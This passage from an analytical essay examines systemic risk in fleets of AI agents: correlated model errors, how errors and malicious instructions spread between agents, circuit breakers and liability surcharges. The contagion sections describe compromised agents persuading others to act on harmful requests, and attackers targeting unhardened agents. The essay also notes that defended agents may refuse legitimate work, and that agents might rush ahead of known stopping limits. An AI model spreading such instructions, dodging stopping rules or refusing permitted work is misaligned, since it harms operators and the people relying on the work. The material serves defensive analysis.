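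The loss in this example is only about 0.5%. If the algorithm put the best candidate first more than about 60.5% of the time, sharing it would be better for both firms, and a perfect ranking would be best of all. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) bounds the loss for any number of firms and sources of advice. The total value of the people hired is at least half of what the best arrangement would achieve.

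Their proof compares the firms' actual choices with the best arrangement. If firms that choose earlier already hire at least half the value in that arrangement, the bound holds immediately. Otherwise, most of that value is still available when the firms that would hire it in the best arrangement get to choose. Firms could then collect at least that much on average by changing their source of advice, so if none of them wants to change, they must already be doing at least as well.

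The guarantee requires each source to be more likely to rank any two candidates correctly than incorrectly. It weakens gradually if sources are biased against some candidates, and disappears if the bias can be arbitrarily strong. The limit also covers only the quality of hires while the algorithm is working, not the damage from an outage that stops every firm's hiring at once.

Using only the better model is still the right choice when it is much more accurate and little harm would result if all its tasks failed together. If a company moved half of its 1,000 daily tasks from a model that gets 1% wrong to one that gets 3% wrong, it would make ten more errors a day, or about 3,650 a year. For marketing copy, those errors would outweigh the benefit of having a second model. For payments, the company could keep the second model on standby and test it regularly, which protects against outages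 without adding daily errors.

### Different brands can have the same blind spot

Models bought from two suppliers may still make the same mistakes. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) distinguishes mistakes caused by chance during training from mistakes caused by the data. If a model gets a case wrong because of its random starting point, retraining it on the same data from a different one may fix the mistake. Under some conditions, the chance that every retrained copy gets the case wrong falls exponentially with the number of copies. Retraining on the same data doesn't help if the data contain no example of the case.

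Suppose one invoice in 1,000 uses an unusual format and the shared training data contain 1,000 invoices. The chance that none of them has this format is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If none does, every model trained on those data may fail on invoices in that format. Reducing that chance to 1% would require about 4,600 invoices. Cohen and colleagues prove that in the worst case no training method can avoid needing more data in this way.

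Training each model on separate data works better. If each of three models has an independent 20% chance of getting a case wrong, all three will get it wrong only 0.8% of the time. But large language models from different companies learn from much of the same public text, which may help explain why their errors overlap so much. A buyer who wants diversity should therefore measure how often the models fail together on its own tasks, and ask whether the second model was trained on any data that the first was not.

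### Separation, quarantine and hardening

These three safeguards work against contagion. Hardening makes agents less likely to adopt an error, for example by adding a warning to their instructions. If a share v of agents is fully immune and agents mix at random, that share of contacts has no effect, so R falls to R × (1 − v). It drops below 1 when

v > 1 − 1/R

At an R of 2.1, roughly the early value for Kimi agents in the study of infected documents, 52% of agents must be immune. At an R of 4.2, 76% must be. If hardening stops only 80% of the infections that would otherwise occur, the share of agents that must be hardened at an R of 2.1 rises from 52% to 65%. If it stops less than 52% of infections at that R, even hardening every agent isn't enough.

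Quarantine shortens the time an agent can infect others. At an R of 2.1, operators have to isolate infected agents within 48% of the usual infectious period. If agents normally stay infectious for two days, operators have about 23 hours. They must also isolate the documents those agents wrote. The main drawback is false alarms. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of clean agents each day removes ten agents a day from a fleet of 1,000, even without an outbreak.

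Protecting the most connected agents first can achieve much more with the same effort, because such an agent is both more likely to catch an error and able to pass it to more others. Suppose 90 agents each have four contacts and ten each have 24, and contacts carry errors in both directions. If 17.5% of contacts transmit an error, R is

0.175 × (90 × 4² + 10 × 24²) / (90 × 4 + 10 × 24) = 2.1

The number of contacts is squared because it affects both how likely an agent is to catch the error and how many others it can pass the error to. Bringing R below 1 takes 53 immune agents if the operator chooses them at random, but only seven if it starts with the busiest. Starting with the busiest helps less if contacts are spread evenly, or if those agents receive many messages but send few. An attacker who learns which agents are immune can also begin the attack with the others.

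Separating agents limits how far an outbreak can spread, but the separation has to cover every route. Nagaraj and Lee distinguish technical routes, such as a shared password or tool, from persuasion, in which a compromised agent makes a harmful request look authorised and another agent carries it out with its own legitimate permissions. If each infected agent infects an average of 0.8 others through technical links and 0.4 by persuasion, auditors who check only the technical links will calculate an R safely below 1, although the combined R is 1.2.

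If persuasion alone gives an R of 1.5, an outbreak that takes off reaches at least 58% of the fleet, however many technical compartments the operator has built. Adding the R values of the two routes assumes that persuaded agents infect others by both routes. If they can only persuade, an outbreak can sustain itself only if at least one route has an R above 1 on its own. Nagaraj and Lee suggest labelling the source of each instruction, denying the user's authority to requests from other agents, and limiting which agents can address each other.

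These safeguards can get in the way of useful work. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, tested two defences in a group of cooperating agents, one of which an attacker had compromised. The defences were general safety instructions and "vaccines", planted memories of having handled malicious requests safely. Both reduced the spread of malicious instructions but tended to make the agents collaborate less well. An agent that has learned to distrust odd requests may also refuse legitimate ones. An operator should therefore measure how much work the agents finish before and after safeguards are added, as well as how many attacks they resist.

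### Stopping the whole market

Circuit breakers pause trading when prices move too far too fast. They are meant to interrupt the feedback in which falling prices cause more selling, and to give people time to find out what is happening.

A brief trading pause helped stop the fall in stock-index futures during the American "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. According to the joint report of the US securities and futures regulators, an investment firm had set a program to sell 75,000 of these futures, worth about $4.1 billion. The program set its pace by recent trading volume and ignored price. Fast traders began passing the contracts back and forth, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster. At 2:45 p.m. the futures exchange automatically paused trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to recover. But the pause covered only that market, and some individual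 shares kept falling and briefly traded for a cent. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

China had the opposite experience in January 2016. Its new rule stopped trading for 15 minutes if the main index moved 5%, and for the rest of the day if it moved 7%. On 4 January, the first day, the market reached both limits. On 7 January it reached the first limit within 13 minutes of opening and the second about two minutes after trading resumed. Regulators suspended the rule that evening. They said it had a "magnet effect", in which investors hurry to sell as prices approach the limit because they fear they won't be able to sell later. The market was already weak, so the rule probably didn't cause the whole fall, but placing the two limits so close together gave investors more reason to hurry.

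Trading firms already have to test their algorithms and be able to halt them in an emergency. *AI ethics and systemic risks in finance* criticizes such rules for assuming that one firm's component causes the trouble. If fifty firms' agents all sell moderately for the same reason, the market may collapse without any firm reaching its own limit. Cecchetti and colleagues therefore recommend stronger circuit breakers, among other measures.

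In the same speech, Breeden asked, as a question for research, whether markets need guardrails "analogous to circuit breakers or kill switches" in case faulty AI models cause a meltdown. The Bank of England is running simulations with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's central bank to learn which features of AI agents make them follow each other. Breeden said trading firms still mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, so there is no evidence from real markets yet.

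The idea transfers to AI with some changes. Software agents act so quickly that even a short pause may break a loop between them, although people need longer to find its cause. Agents can also read the rule and may rush to act before a known limit is reached, as investors did in China. Outside trading, a stop can do harm. An agent halted halfway through a data migration may leave records in two places, and halting all payment agents stops the payments they handle. Each agent therefore needs a safe way to stop that its operator has rehearsed. A stop that applies only to AI also requires authorities to know which actions come from AI. Germany requires traders to tag algorithmic orders, but many other uses of agents have no such label.

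### Making firms pay for harm to others

A firm has too little reason to buy protection when others bear most of the harm. For example, a safeguard might cost 30 a year and cut the annual chance of a serious failure from 15% to 5%. If a failure would cost the firm 100 and everyone else 400, the safeguard would save the firm an average of only 10 a year, so the firm wouldn't buy it, even though the average saving for everyone, including the firm, would be 50.

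Nagaraj and Lee find that this underinvestment grows with how far a company's failure can spread. A surcharge can correct it by making the company pay for the expected harm to others. In the example, the surcharge would be 60 a year without the safeguard and 20 with it. The company would then save 50 by spending 30.

Legal liability could have the same effect, but it depends on proving who caused the harm. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds little evidence that major AI developers would be unable to pay for the harm they cause. But it considers them unlikely to be held liable for many harms from interactions among agents, because causation is hard to prove. Larger insurance policies alone would therefore not solve the problem.

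Banks with high systemic scores face a surcharge, which requires them to hold extra capital. Mehta proposes similarly stricter requirements for AI laboratories whose failure would have wide effects. Cecchetti and colleagues also want AI providers and users to bear some of the risk. A surcharge can work even against irreversible harm because it is meant to change decisions before a failure rather than repair the damage afterwards.

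It is hard to decide what to base a surcharge on. Neither training compute nor the number of customers shows how hard a model would be to replace, which is also a problem with the AI Act's criteria. It would be better to charge for urgent work that no other provider could take over in time, but nobody currently collects that information. A surcharge can also backfire if it pushes customers towards a cheaper, less reliable provider, or if only the largest companies can afford the paperwork.

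### Is prevention the only safeguard that works?

Nagaraj and Lee claim that when harm is both shared and irreversible, only changes made beforehand can remove it, not detection, backups or extra agents. The simplest change is to take away an agent's ability to take the harmful action, for example by not giving it permission to delete the backups.

They prove a version of this for a single agent. Suppose an irreversible event costs at least θ and has probability p, and the company looks at its average loss in the worst share s of cases. If the agent keeps the ability to cause the event, that average is at least

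θ × p/s

as long as p is no larger than s. In their illustration, θ is $50,000, p is about 0.59% and s is 1%, so the average is almost $30,000. The company's limit is $2,500. No amount of review or backup closes the gap, because neither appears in the formula.

They don't appear because the proof assumes that review can't stop the irreversible action. This is reasonable if a supervisor reads the logs in the evening, but not if a person has to approve each action first. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that if review blocks a share of such actions, the minimum loss falls by the same share. Review would have to block about 92% of them to bring $30,000 down to $2,500. In their simulation, the losses were often much larger than $50,000. The worst-case average was about $148,000, which would raise the required share to about 98%.

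A careful person who approves a few large payments a day might achieve that. A second agent on the same model probably wouldn't, if it misses close to the 78% of errors estimated earlier. High volume makes the problem worse. In another of their simulations, review alone left about a 0.066% chance of an irreversible event per session, which would mean about 660 such events a year for a company with a million sessions.

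For a whole fleet, the claim is also less absolute than "only prevention". In Nagaraj and Lee's formula, the shared part of the loss depends on

share of agents exposed × (1 − strength of prevention)

Halving the share of agents exposed to the same fault therefore does as much good as preventing half the harm. The result also assumes that exposure doesn't spread. If agents can persuade each other to take risky actions, limiting which agents can address which others is another way to reduce the loss. The paper reaches a similar conclusion about monitoring agents while they work, assuming that monitoring can't influence the irreversible step.

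Prevention usually makes an agent less useful. A payment agent that can't pay new accounts, for example, can't take on new suppliers. But whether an action is irreversible depends partly on how the system is designed. A company could hold every first payment to a new account for 24 hours and have someone confirm the bank details with the supplier by telephone before releasing the money. The delay would annoy some suppliers, but it would give reviewers time to catch a bad payment before it became irreversible.
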